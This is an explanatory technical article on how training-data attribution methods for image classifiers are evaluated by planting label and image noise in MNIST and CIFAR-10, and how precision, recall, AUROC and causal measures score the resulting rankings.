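# Injected Noise as Ground Truth for Evaluating Training-Data Attribution in Image Classifiers

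## Training-data attribution and why its answers are hard to check

Training-data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a trained model's behaviour. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits labels a plain 1 as a 7. The classifier learned from tens of thousands of example images, and some of them may have caused the mistake, such as 7s with hardly any crossbar or 1s mislabelled as 7. An attribution method ranks the training images by how much they contributed to the error.

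Usually nobody knows whether an attribution method has ranked the training examples correctly, so researchers often test these methods on errors they introduce themselves. They corrupt some labels or images, train a classifier on the result, and check whether the method ranks the corrupted examples first.

### The classifier and its data

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class. Its prediction is the most probable class. The function has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are determined by the training set, a collection of images labeled by class. A separate test set is kept out of training and used to measure how well the classifier does on new images.

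The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on one example. It is close to zero when the classifier gives the example's label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training aims to make the average loss over the training set small. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. An image of a 1 labelled 7 is treated like any other image, and each time it comes up, it nudges the parameters towards classing similar shapes as sevens.

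Two datasets dominate the tests. The first is MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*). Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, with grey values from 0 to 255 (full ink), and is labelled with a digit from 0 to 9. Half the digits come from employees of the US Census Bureau and half from high-school students, whose writing is harder to read. MNIST is easy by modern standards. A linear classifier gets 88% of the test images right, and by 1998 convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, had an error rate below 1%, so a classifier trained on all of clean MNIST makes few errors to explain.

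CIFAR-10 is harder. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 5,000 training images in each.

### Taking one image away

The most direct way to find out what a training image did is to remove it and train again. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that come from the full training set and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for those that come from the same set without the example $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on the loss $L$ at a test example is then

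$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta).$$

When the test example is the misread 1, a negative difference means that removing $z$ lowered the loss on it, so $z$ was doing harm, while a positive difference means $z$ was helping.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the usual formal definition of an attribution method as a function that takes a test input and a training set and returns one real-valued score per training example. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that methods usually define influence as the change in the model's predictions had the example not been in the training set. Most methods try to estimate this change or something close to it. Because this definition is counterfactual, a training image can be influential without looking like the test image or having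 a wrong label.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a tool from robust statistics to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. They start by changing an example's weight slightly instead of deleting it. Each of the $n$ training examples has weight $1/n$ in the average training loss. Changing the weight of $z$ by a small $\epsilon$ slightly shifts the best parameters. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ cancels the original weight, which is the same as removing $z$.

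How far do the parameters shift? At the optimum the gradients of all the training examples cancel out. Extra weight on $z$ upsets the balance, and the parameters have to move until the gradients cancel again. For a very small $\epsilon$ the movement per unit of extra weight is $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by the gradient at the test example turns this movement into a change in test loss:

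$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient gives the direction and strength with which $z$ pulls on the parameters. The pull is strong when the classifier fits $z$ badly, so it tends to be strong for an image whose label differs from those of similar images.

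The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters. The Hessian measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. The same pull moves the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, because a change there would quickly raise the loss on the other training examples.

The test gradient then shows how much that movement matters for the one test image in question.

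The influence formula has a minus sign because giving a training example more weight moves the parameters against that example's gradient, which lowers its loss. If the training and test gradients agree (after the correction for curvature), the same movement also lowers the test loss, so the influence is negative and $z$ helps. If they conflict, the influence is positive and $z$ harms. The predicted leave-one-out effect is $-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}})$, so removing a training image with a large positive influence on the misread 1 should reduce the loss there. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) drops the minus sign so that a high score means a helpful example, and anyone comparing results across papers has to check which convention each one uses.

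Koh and Liang used a classifier that separates ones from sevens in MNIST to show why the formula needs each factor. Without the Hessian, the formula wrongly rated every training image with the test image's label as helpful and every other image as harmful. In fact, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image, including a correctly labelled 7 so unlike the test 7 that its presence made the right answer less likely. Without the training-loss factor, the formula exaggerated the influence of many images that the classifier already fitted well.

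The derivation assumes that the training loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Neural networks break these assumptions. The Hessian of a large network is also too big to write down (a million parameters would give it a trillion entries), so Koh and Liang computed only its products with vectors. They then retrained models to check the predicted changes in the loss on a misclassified test image. For logistic regression (a simple linear classifier that satisfies the assumptions) on all ten MNIST digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely over the 500 most influential training images.

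For a small convolutional network, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. The network had only 2,616 parameters and was trained on a tenth of the MNIST training set, and each "retraining" continued from the existing parameters instead of starting afresh. Mucsányi and colleagues read the plot less favorably, because the points fall into two groups that follow the overall trend, with little correlation inside either group. So a good match for a linear model is some reason to trust the formula on a network, but hardly enough to skip checking.

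### Why the true answer is rarely available

Checking an attribution means retraining the model, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that researchers often use leave-one-out retraining as the ground truth for other methods. To get the effect of every training example, Mucsányi and colleagues count one training run per example plus one for the full set, which comes to 60,001 runs for MNIST. At a minute each, these would take about six weeks. That is inconvenient for a small classifier and infeasible for a model that takes days to train. *Concept Influence* (2026) says leave-one-out retraining takes a prohibitive amount of compute even for small models.

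One run per example may not be enough either. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to check only 50 training examples for a small language model. It repeated the check 50 times, each time training one model on all the data and 50 more with one example left out of each. Repeats are necessary because random variation between training runs can easily hide the effect of a single example, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) demonstrated on a small regression task.

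A worse problem is that leave-one-out can miss examples that cause a failure together, and more computing does little to solve this. If a training set contains 200 images of the digit 1 labeled 7, removing any one of them leaves 199, so the classifier still misreads ones. Each image therefore has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, even though the 200 together may be the whole cause of the failure. *Integrated Influence* (2025) criticizes methods built on leave-one-out for perturbing a single example and overlooking collective influence.

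There are far too many groups of training examples to test the effect of removing each one. Twenty suspect images already form more than a million subsets, and the number of subsets of the MNIST training set has over 18,000 digits. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) face this problem in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*. They start from a failure set, the test examples that the trained model gets wrong, and want the subset of training examples whose removal would most raise the probability of the correct answers on it. Finding that subset exactly would require searching every subset. The Shapley value, a scheme from game theory that averages an example's contribution over all the groups it could join, is hard to calculate exactly for the same reason. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, states that an exact calculation takes $2^n$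 training runs for $n$ examples.

Practical methods avoid this problem by summing individual effects. Those in *Bergson* assume that removing a group has roughly the same effect as the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. Tanno and colleagues use a first-order approximation that also turns a group's score into a sum of individual scores, so finding the worst thousand examples only requires scoring each example once and taking the top thousand. This makes the computation manageable, but it assumes that effects add up, which the two hundred mislabelled examples put in doubt, and testing that assumption takes more retraining.

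### Planting errors whose location is known

When the true causes of a failure are impractical to find, an experimenter can try to introduce known ones. Tanno and colleagues did this for the confusion in the opening example by randomly switching labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 in MNIST or cat and dog in CIFAR-10, and training classifiers on the result. The test errors were then concentrated in those classes. The experimenters also had a corruption record, a list of exactly which training examples they had altered. They could compare it with the results of any method of cause identification, which ranks training examples by how much they contributed to a failure set. Tanno and colleagues call such controlled experiments necessary for validating these methods, though they put the phrase "ground truths" in quotation marks.

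Label noise consists of wrong labels introduced on purpose, and input noise consists of alterations to the images themselves, such as random specks. For both, attribution results can be compared with a record of which examples were altered. In 2017, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam email dataset and ranked the emails by self-influence, the estimated effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example. More recently, *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports a test with flipped MNIST labels in which the score measures each training image's contribution to test misclassifications.

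Much of the appeal of injected noise is that it saves compute. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), checks that compare a method's predictions with retrained models typically need hundreds or even thousands of training runs, while detecting noisy labels usually takes much less compute. With a record of which examples were corrupted, one trained classifier can be enough to score a ranking.

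The experimenter wants to conclude that a method which ranks the planted errors first can find the causes of failure in ordinary data, but this conclusion depends on five premises.

1. The corruption record separates bad examples from sound ones. Everything on the list is bad and everything off it is fine. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) relies on this premise in treating random flips of 10% of the labels as "a ground-truth split" into clean and noisy subsets.

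2. The altered examples caused the failures. The classifier misreads ones as sevens because of the switched labels, and would have read them correctly without the switch. Tanno and colleagues adopt a broader version as a working assumption: harmful training examples are the main reason for the failure set, and other possible reasons, such as a poor outcome of the optimisation, fall outside their study.

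3. Unaltered examples caused no comparable share of the failures. A method that places an untouched image near the top of its ranking has therefore made a mistake, and the score is right to count it as one.

4. A method can rank the altered examples first only by measuring influence. No other property of those examples, such as a high training loss or an odd appearance, would put them in the same order.

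5. What holds for injected errors holds for natural ones. A method that finds labels flipped at random by a script will also find the labels that a human annotator got wrong, along with whatever other faults lead to failures in data that nobody has tampered with.

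## How noise is injected and how a ranking is scored

An experimenter can make a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong by picking 5,000 images at random and giving each a random incorrect label. The experimenter can just as easily swap labels only between cats and dogs, or leave the labels alone and damage the images. The choice affects what the classifier learns from the errors, and therefore how hard they are to find.

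### Wrong labels

Uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, treats every class alike. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, define it by a flip probability, here written $p$. With $C$ classes,

$$P(\text{label } j \mid \text{class } i) = \frac{p}{C-1} \ \text{ for } j \neq i, \qquad P(\text{label } i \mid \text{class } i) = 1-p.$$

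With ten classes and $p = 0.1$, an image of a cat keeps its label with probability 0.9 and gets each of the nine wrong labels, such as "frog", with probability about 0.011.

The number of wrong labels depends on the script. Flipping each CIFAR-10 label independently with probability 0.1 gives about 5,000 errors, though the count typically varies by about 70 either way. A script that draws the new label from all ten classes leaves about a tenth of the chosen images with their original label, and the corruption record should exclude those images.

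Class-dependent noise, also called asymmetric noise, makes some confusions likelier than others. A transition matrix describes it. Each row stands for a true class, each column for a label in the altered training set, and each entry is the probability of that label. These two matrices cover the digits 1, 3 and 7, in that order, with a flip probability of 0.3 for every class that the noise touches:

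$$T_{\text{uniform}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.15 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.70 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.15 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{\text{class-dependent}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0 & 0.30 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.30 & 0 & 0.70 \end{pmatrix}$$

Uniform noise spreads the mislabelled 1s across all the other classes, while the class-dependent matrix labels them all as 7s, so the classifier is trained repeatedly on the same mistake. The matrix also leaves the labels of the 3s unchanged, so if the three classes are equally large, only 20% of all labels are wrong, compared with 30% under uniform noise.

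Tanno and colleagues used class-dependent matrices to inject confusions between similar classes. Myrtakis and colleagues picked one class at random and relabeled some of its images as one other class. They cite earlier work in which 20% class-dependent noise lowered test accuracy by up to about 20%.

A third design takes the new label from a classifier. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, changed 10% of the labels to the highest-scoring wrong class. Two cat images can therefore get different wrong labels, such as "frog" and "dog", depending on what each one looks like. Because of this dependence on the image, a matrix of class probabilities can't fully describe the noise. These errors are presumably harder to find than those from uniform noise, since the wrong labels are somewhat plausible.

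Rule-based noise changes the labels of some of the training records that meet a condition. In *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0*, Wu, Flokas and colleagues (2020) relabelled 30%, 50% or 70% of the ones in MNIST as sevens. Ones make up about a tenth of the data, so this changed about 3%, 5% or 7% of all labels, and "30% noise" is ambiguous unless it is clear whether the percentage is of the ones or of all labels. No sevens were relabelled as ones. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* uses a similar design, keeping only the fours and nines of MNIST and relabelling 20% of the nines as fours.

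A rule can match many more examples than it relabels. When Wu and colleagues labelled every email containing "http" as spam, the rule matched 13% of the training emails. But 76% of those were already labelled spam, so only about 3% of all labels changed. A list of corrupted emails that included every match would be mostly wrong.

### Altered images

The simplest input noise consists of random changes to pixel values. Tanno and colleagues added salt-and-pepper noise to MNIST, setting scattered pixels to 0 or 255, and Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10, shifting pixel values by random amounts drawn from a normal distribution. They corrupted 30% of the images in four classes of each dataset (1, 6, 7 and 9 in MNIST; plane, bird, cat and dog in CIFAR-10), or about 12% of each training set.

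Experimenters can also use ready-made image corruptions. MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C are versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with standard corruptions. Myrtakis and colleagues used two of these corruptions, brightness changes and stripes.

The same paper tests images from another dataset as noise. The experimenters added pictures from one class of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, to MNIST and CIFAR-10, and added handwritten digits to Fashion-MNIST. A shirt has no correct label among the digits, so they assigned a random class.

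Adversarial images contain small changes computed to fool a classifier. Tanno and colleagues made theirs with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. They computed the shifts on separate classifiers trained on clean data, and labelled each altered image with the class those classifiers predicted for it. An image that still looks like a 1 can therefore enter the training set labelled as a 7, so the injected noise is partly label noise.

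Finally, the experimenter can make the same alteration to some training images of a single class, as in *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024). For example, the experimenter might add a small white square to the corner of some frog images. The classifier may then learn to label images with the square as frogs. To test this, the experimenter removes the real frogs from the test set, adds the square to all the other test images, and keeps those that the classifier now labels as frogs. An attribution method succeeds on one of these images if the training image it ranks highest has the square.

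This design comes closer than most to showing that the planted alteration caused the failures, although the classifier might have labeled a few of the test images as frogs even without the square. The design also works only if the mark makes the classifier mislabel test images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment it mostly did not, which left only 72 test images to score.

quanda, a software toolkit for evaluating attribution methods, includes ready-made MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests with wrong labels, class-specific marks and foreign images.

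### From altered data to a ranking

The procedure is much the same for every kind of noise. The experimenter alters part of the training set and keeps the corruption record, which Myrtakis and colleagues call an "error table", with a yes or no for each training example. The classifier then trains on the altered data, the attribution method scores every training example, and the examples are sorted with the most suspicious on top. The experimenter uses the record only after this, to evaluate the ranking. For instance, in the label-noise experiments in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the scores use the labels that the classifier trained on, and the record serves only for evaluation.

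The scoring step hides a choice. Influence belongs to a pair, one training image and one test image, but a ranking needs a single number per training image. Self-influence solves this by pairing each training image with itself. Other scores combine the influences on many held-out images, and there are several ways of doing so:

- A plain sum lets opposite effects cancel. A training image that raises the loss on one test image by 5 and lowers it on another by 5 gets a total of zero, the same as an image with no effect at all.
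- A mean of absolute values avoids the cancelling but no longer distinguishes help from harm.
- A score called GD-class adds up the influences within each class and takes the lowest of the sums.

Myrtakis and colleagues compared these three and self-influence, using the same estimator, TracIn, for all four. TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), multiplies gradients at several points during training and needs no Hessian. On uniform label noise, self-influence did best and the plain sum did worst. A poor result can therefore come from how the influences were added up, even if the influences themselves are sound.

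Cause identification uses only the held-out images that the classifier gets wrong. Tanno and colleagues computed influence on half of the misclassified test images and kept the other half for removal tests.

### Settings that change the result

The noise rate and the affected classes are both worth reporting, but their effects can be hard to separate. Myrtakis and colleagues found that self-influence did much worse when only one class had wrong labels, especially with networks trained from scratch. But these experiments also had fewer wrong labels overall, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from concentrating them in one class.

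Training length matters because a network that trains for long enough memorizes its wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) saved their networks after 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 epochs (passes through the training set). Early on, the training loss separated wrong labels from right ones well. After 40 epochs, the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels. On the noisiest set of human-made labels, training loss and self-influence then scored only 0.73 to 0.76, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

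Published tests differ a lot in when they stop training. Tanno and colleagues stopped after five epochs without progress on held-out data. The CIFAR-10 network in the TracIn paper trained until it had 99.6% accuracy on its training set, so it had fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones. Its test accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 93.4% when trained on clean labels. Readers can learn little about the attribution methods by comparing detection rates between two such experiments unless they know when training stopped.

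Data augmentation has a related effect. Training the network on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the images usually makes an individual wrong label harder to memorise. Tanno and colleagues did not use data augmentation.

For their CIFAR-10 test, Myrtakis and colleagues started from a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and continued training it on the altered data. The earlier training probably included many of the altered images with their correct labels, which should make the flipped labels easier to detect.

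A ranking's score also depends on chance. The random seed determines which labels flip, the initial parameters and the order of the training images. Nguyen and colleagues found that the share of wrong labels near the top of a ranking varied widely from one training run to the next. Experiments commonly use five seeds, though Koh and Liang repeated their spam experiment 40 times with different flips.

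*f-INE* (2025) reports mean recall on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images over three training runs, with variances of 0.01 to 0.03 depending on the method. If these are variances, as stated, then 0.02 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.14, about as large as the 10% to 14% average lead the paper reports for its own method. Three runs are hardly enough to confirm a difference of that size.

Small training sets make the scores even coarser. *Integrated Influence* uses 1,000 images with 100 wrong labels, so each wrong label found raises recall by one percentage point.

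### Precision, recall and F1

Let $n$ be the number of training images, $K$ the number of altered ones, and $h_k$ the number of altered images among the top $k$ of the ranking. Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ that the experimenter altered. Recall at $k$ is the share of all altered images that the top $k$ contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{h_k}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{h_k}{K}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2h_k}{k+K}.$$

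Suppose a method ranks ten training images, two of them altered, and places the altered ones first and fourth. The top four contain both altered images, so at $k = 4$ recall is 1 and precision is 0.5. The top two contain one altered image and one unaltered image, so at $k = 2$ precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

Precision, recall and F1 are always equal when the cut-off $k$ equals the number of altered images, $K$. Each unaltered image in the top $K$ displaces one altered image, so there are as many false alarms as misses. All three scores are then $h_K/K$, where $h_K$ is the number of altered images in the top $K$. Myrtakis and colleagues set their cut-off by the known noise rate, so their F1 equals their precision. Someone cleaning real data cannot choose this cut-off because they do not know $K$.

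A cut-off can also be a fixed score. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, almost 90% of the flipped images and 0.40% of the others exceeded a certain influence threshold. The training set had 11,791 images, about 1,190 of them flipped, so roughly 1,070 flipped and 40 unflipped images passed, a precision of about 0.96. With the same two rates but only 50 flipped images, roughly half of the images above the threshold would be false alarms.

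### Scores for the whole ranking

A detection curve plots recall against the share of the ranking inspected so far, so it doesn't require a cut-off. In the TracIn paper's CIFAR-10 test, the first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for the other methods. Inspecting the same share in random order would have found 20%.

A ranking can be scored by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* explains this as the probability that a randomly chosen noisy example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If two noisy images rank first and fourth among ten, there are 16 pairs of one noisy and one clean image. The first-place image ranks above all eight clean images and the fourth-place image ranks above six, so the AUROC is 14/16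 = 0.875. *dattri* (2024), a data attribution library, lists AUROC as a standard metric for detecting noisy labels.

Yolcu and colleagues use the area under the detection curve, rescaled so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the example, recall is 0.5 after each of the first three images and 1 after each of the remaining seven, so it averages 0.85. The best ranking would average 0.95 and the worst 0.15. Rescaling gives (0.85 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15) = 0.875.

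This score is the same as AUROC, because both run from 0 to 1 and both rise by a fixed step whenever an altered image moves up past an unaltered one. Papers that use different names for the score can therefore be compared directly, at least on this point.

Average precision puts more weight on the top of the list. It takes the precision at the position of each altered image and averages these values. The first altered image is at position one, where precision is 1, and the second is at position four, where precision is 0.5, so the average precision is 0.75.

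Wu and colleagues look only at the first $K$ positions. They plot recall at every cut-off up to $K$, call the result a corruption-recall curve, and define a normalised area under it:

$$\text{AUC}_{CR} = \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{recall at } k.$$

The normalisation works well only for large $K$. A perfect ranking has recall $k/K$ at each cut-off, so it scores $(K+1)/K$, which is 1.002 with 500 corruptions but 1.5 with two. The ranking in the example, which has two corruptions, scores 1 even though it has an unaltered image in second place.

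### Chance and the best attainable score

None of these numbers means much without the score of a random ranking. For the ten images they compare as follows:

| Score | Altered images ranked 1st and 4th | Expected by chance | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, recall and F1 at 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Precision at 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Recall at 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| AUROC, or rescaled area under the detection curve | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |
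| Average precision | 0.75 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Area under the corruption-recall curve | 1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

A random ranking has an expected precision of $K/n$, the noise rate, and an expected recall of $k/n$ at every cut-off $k$. Its expected average precision is well above the noise rate in a set of ten images but almost equal to it in a set of thousands. These chance levels matter when comparing results across noise rates. Myrtakis and colleagues varied the noise rate from 1% to 30% and found that the F1 of self-influence was lower at small rates. But a random ranking would have scored about 0.01 at 1% noise and 0.30 at 30%, so some of the difference comes from the metric.

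The chance level for AUROC is 0.5 at any noise rate. A score far below 0.5 shows that the method separates wrong labels from correct ones but ranks them in the wrong order. In experiments by Yolcu and colleagues, one gradient-similarity method scored 0.030 on mislabelled MNIST images because it put nearly all the wrong labels at the bottom. Reversing its ranking would give 0.970.

AUROC can make a method look more useful than it is when corruptions are rare. Suppose a training set of 50,000 images has 500 wrong labels, and a method ranks all of them just behind 2,475 correctly labelled images. Every wrong label then ranks above 95% of the correct ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. But precision at 500 is zero, so a person who checked the top 500 images would find no wrong labels. Average precision is only 0.09.

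When the cut-off $k$ exceeds the number of altered images $K$, precision cannot be higher than $K/k$, because there are only $K$ images to find. The precision of 0.5 at a cut-off of four in the table is therefore the best possible result, whereas the same precision at a cut-off of two is mediocre. Li, Zhao and colleagues trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with noise rates from 5% to 40%, and among other scores they report precision in the top 1%, 5% and 10% of the ranking. At the lowest noise rate there are 2,250 wrong labels, while the top 10% contains 4,500 images, so precision there cannot exceed 0.5. The top 1% contains only 450 images, so a method with a precision of 1 there still finds only a fifth of the wrong labels.

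## Altered, influential and harmful examples

Precision, recall and AUROC all measure how near the top of a ranking the altered images are. The experimenter usually wants to know which images made the classifier fail, and that is a different question. The phrase "ground truth" runs together three properties of a training example:

- **Altered.** The experimenter changed its label or its image. This is a fact about the example's history, and the corruption record settles it.
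- **Influential.** Removing the example and retraining changes the model. This is a causal fact, and a list of alterations cannot settle it.
- **Harmful.** Removing the example and retraining reduces the chosen failures. This is a causal fact with a direction, and it depends on the failure set, since the same image can harm one test image and help another.

Designers of corruption tests have in mind examples that are both altered and harmful, such as a 7 relabelled as 1 that makes the classifier misread similar sevens. But an altered example can be harmless. A few specks may leave the image legible, or the wrong label may belong to an image unlike anything in the test set. Some of the noise that experimenters added to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images did very little damage. An unaltered example can also be harmful, like the correctly labelled but misleading 7 that Koh and Liang found in MNIST.

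A method that measured harm perfectly would rank harmful unaltered images above harmless altered ones, which would lower its score for finding altered images. Some recent work evaluates the detection of altered images and the measurement of harm separately. *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores the recovery of flipped labels by each image's original class, and tests the effect of deletion separately by retraining.

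### A failure that no single image causes

A nearest-neighbour classifier makes the difference easy to see, because we can work out the effect of every removal by hand. The classifier stores the training images and gives a new image the most common label among the $k$ stored images closest to it. For example, with $k = 5$, the nearest neighbours of a test image of a 7 might be four sevens mislabelled as 1 and one correctly labelled seven. The next-nearest images are all correctly labelled sevens.

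| Change to the training set | Votes for 1 | Votes for 7 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| Remove the correct neighbour | 4 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
| Remove one mislabelled neighbour | 3 | 2 | 1 (wrong) |
| Remove two mislabelled neighbours | 2 | 3 | 7 (right) |

When a mislabelled image is removed, the next-nearest 7 takes its place in the vote. Removing only one does not change the prediction, so all four have a leave-one-out effect of zero. But removing any two of them corrects the prediction, and the error has no other cause in the training set.

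A fifth mislabelled image, far from every test image, would also have a leave-one-out effect of zero, but for that image zero is correct. The corruption record would then list five altered images, four of which cause the failure, and leave-one-out would not distinguish those four from the fifth.

The final example adds a correctly labelled but ambiguous image, a 1 whose top stroke is so long that it looks like a 7. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a second test 7 are this image, two sevens mislabelled as 1 and two correctly labelled sevens, and the next-nearest image is another correctly labelled 7. The vote is three to two for 1, and removing any one of the three images labelled 1 corrects it. The ambiguous image is therefore exactly as harmful as each mislabelled one, but a method that ranks all three highest has a precision of only two thirds. The ambiguous image does harm only because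 the two sevens are mislabelled, since with correct labels they would help outvote it four to one.

The zeros in the first example depend partly on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is the share of votes for the right class instead of the final decision, removing one mislabelled neighbour raises it from 0.2 to 0.4. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) call valuation by vote share soft-label and valuation by final decision hard-label. They illustrate the weakness of leave-one-out using hard-label valuation with five neighbours. When they added a copy of every point to a small two-dimensional dataset, the number of training points with a non-zero leave-one-out value fell from three to zero.

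A neural network's loss behaves more like the vote share. Each of the four mislabelled images would probably have a small effect on the loss, so a ranking could still place them high, but the size of each effect would be a poor guide to their combined effect.

### Probability of sufficiency

*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016), an early study of injected errors, describes the same problem. In its opening example, a faulty script has labelled all five cars in a training set as animals, and the classifier then classifies a test car as an animal. Changing the label of any single training image does not change that prediction.

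They compare this to an election in which 56 people vote for A and 45 for B. No single voter decided the result, since A would have won without any one of them, but everyone who voted for A contributed. One can measure a vote's contribution by how often it would be decisive across the other ways the remaining votes could have gone. Voters can then matter to different degrees, and California, with 55 votes in the US electoral college, is decisive in many more of these alternatives than Wyoming, with three.

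For training data, each alternative "world" is a different labelling of the training set. The measure, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of sufficiency. For a training example $i$ it is

$$\text{PS}_i = P(\text{failure after } i \text{ gets its recorded label} \mid \text{no failure, and } i \text{ has another label}).$$

In principle the calculation goes as follows:

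1. Draw a random labelling of the training set, usually close to the recorded one.
2. Train on it, and keep it only if example $i$ has a different label from the recorded one and the failure does not occur.
3. Give example $i$ its recorded label and train again.
4. Count how often the failure comes back.

In the nearest-neighbour example, suppose each label has a 10% chance of differing from the recorded one. The probability of sufficiency for one of the four mislabelled neighbours covers only the cases where that neighbour is labelled 7 and the prediction is right. In those cases, at most two of the other four neighbours are labelled 1. Changing the neighbour's label back to 1 restores the error only if exactly two of them are, so its probability of sufficiency is about 0.90. This value depends on the assumed error rate. If every label were equally likely to be 1 or 7, it would be 6/11,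 or about 0.55.

*Responsibility and blame* grades joint causes differently, assigning each a degree of responsibility based on how many other changes are needed before it becomes decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. For a mislabelled neighbour, one other removal is enough, so its responsibility is 1/2.

The Shapley value is another option. *Data Shapley* (2019) proposes it because leave-one-out does not meet the paper's conditions for a fair valuation. The related Banzhaf value averages an example's effect over subsets of the training set, giving each subset equal weight. If there are plenty of correctly labelled sevens nearby, adding a mislabelled neighbour turns a right prediction into a wrong one when exactly two of the other three mislabelled neighbours are present. This happens in three eighths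 of the subsets.

| Score for the first test 7 | Each mislabelled neighbour | Correct neighbour | Distant mislabelled image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect on the prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of sufficiency (10% label errors) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value (large training set) | −0.375 | about 0 | about 0 |

All three alternatives separate the four causes from the distant image, which leave-one-out cannot do. Chakarov and colleagues built a tool called PSI to avoid most of the retraining that the probability of sufficiency requires. PSI records intermediate values during one training run and uses them to approximate the results of training on other labels. It works for logistic regression and boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees.

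### The 2016 experiments

Chakarov and colleagues tested PSI on four datasets, none of them images, after adding errors to the training labels. The errors in the two real datasets were systematic. In a set of film reviews, they chose a word that appears in 10% of the reviews and labelled all of those reviews negative. In census data, they labelled everyone in a demographic group that made up 10% of the people as having a high income. Some of these labels were presumably already correct, so fewer than 10% would have changed. In the two synthetic datasets, they flipped 10% of the labels at random. They then ran PSI on the test errors that the noise had introduced, flipped the labels of the training examples it identified as suspect without inspecting them, and retrained.

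| Dataset and classifier | Errors | Identification score | Validation error: clean → noisy → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, logistic regression | Systematic | 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.24 → 0.19 |
| Film reviews, decision trees | Systematic | 1.00 | 0.18 → 0.26 → 0.21 |
| Census income, logistic regression | Systematic | 0.70 | 0.19 → 0.25 → 0.23 |
| Census income, decision trees | Systematic | 1.00 | 0.18 → 0.24 → 0.19 |
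| Two separate clusters, logistic regression | Random | 0.93 | 0.01 → 0.03 → 0.02 |
| Two separate clusters, decision trees | Random | 0.38 | 0.01 → 0.02 → 0.02 |
| "Concentric" data, logistic regression | Random | 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.49 → 0.48 |
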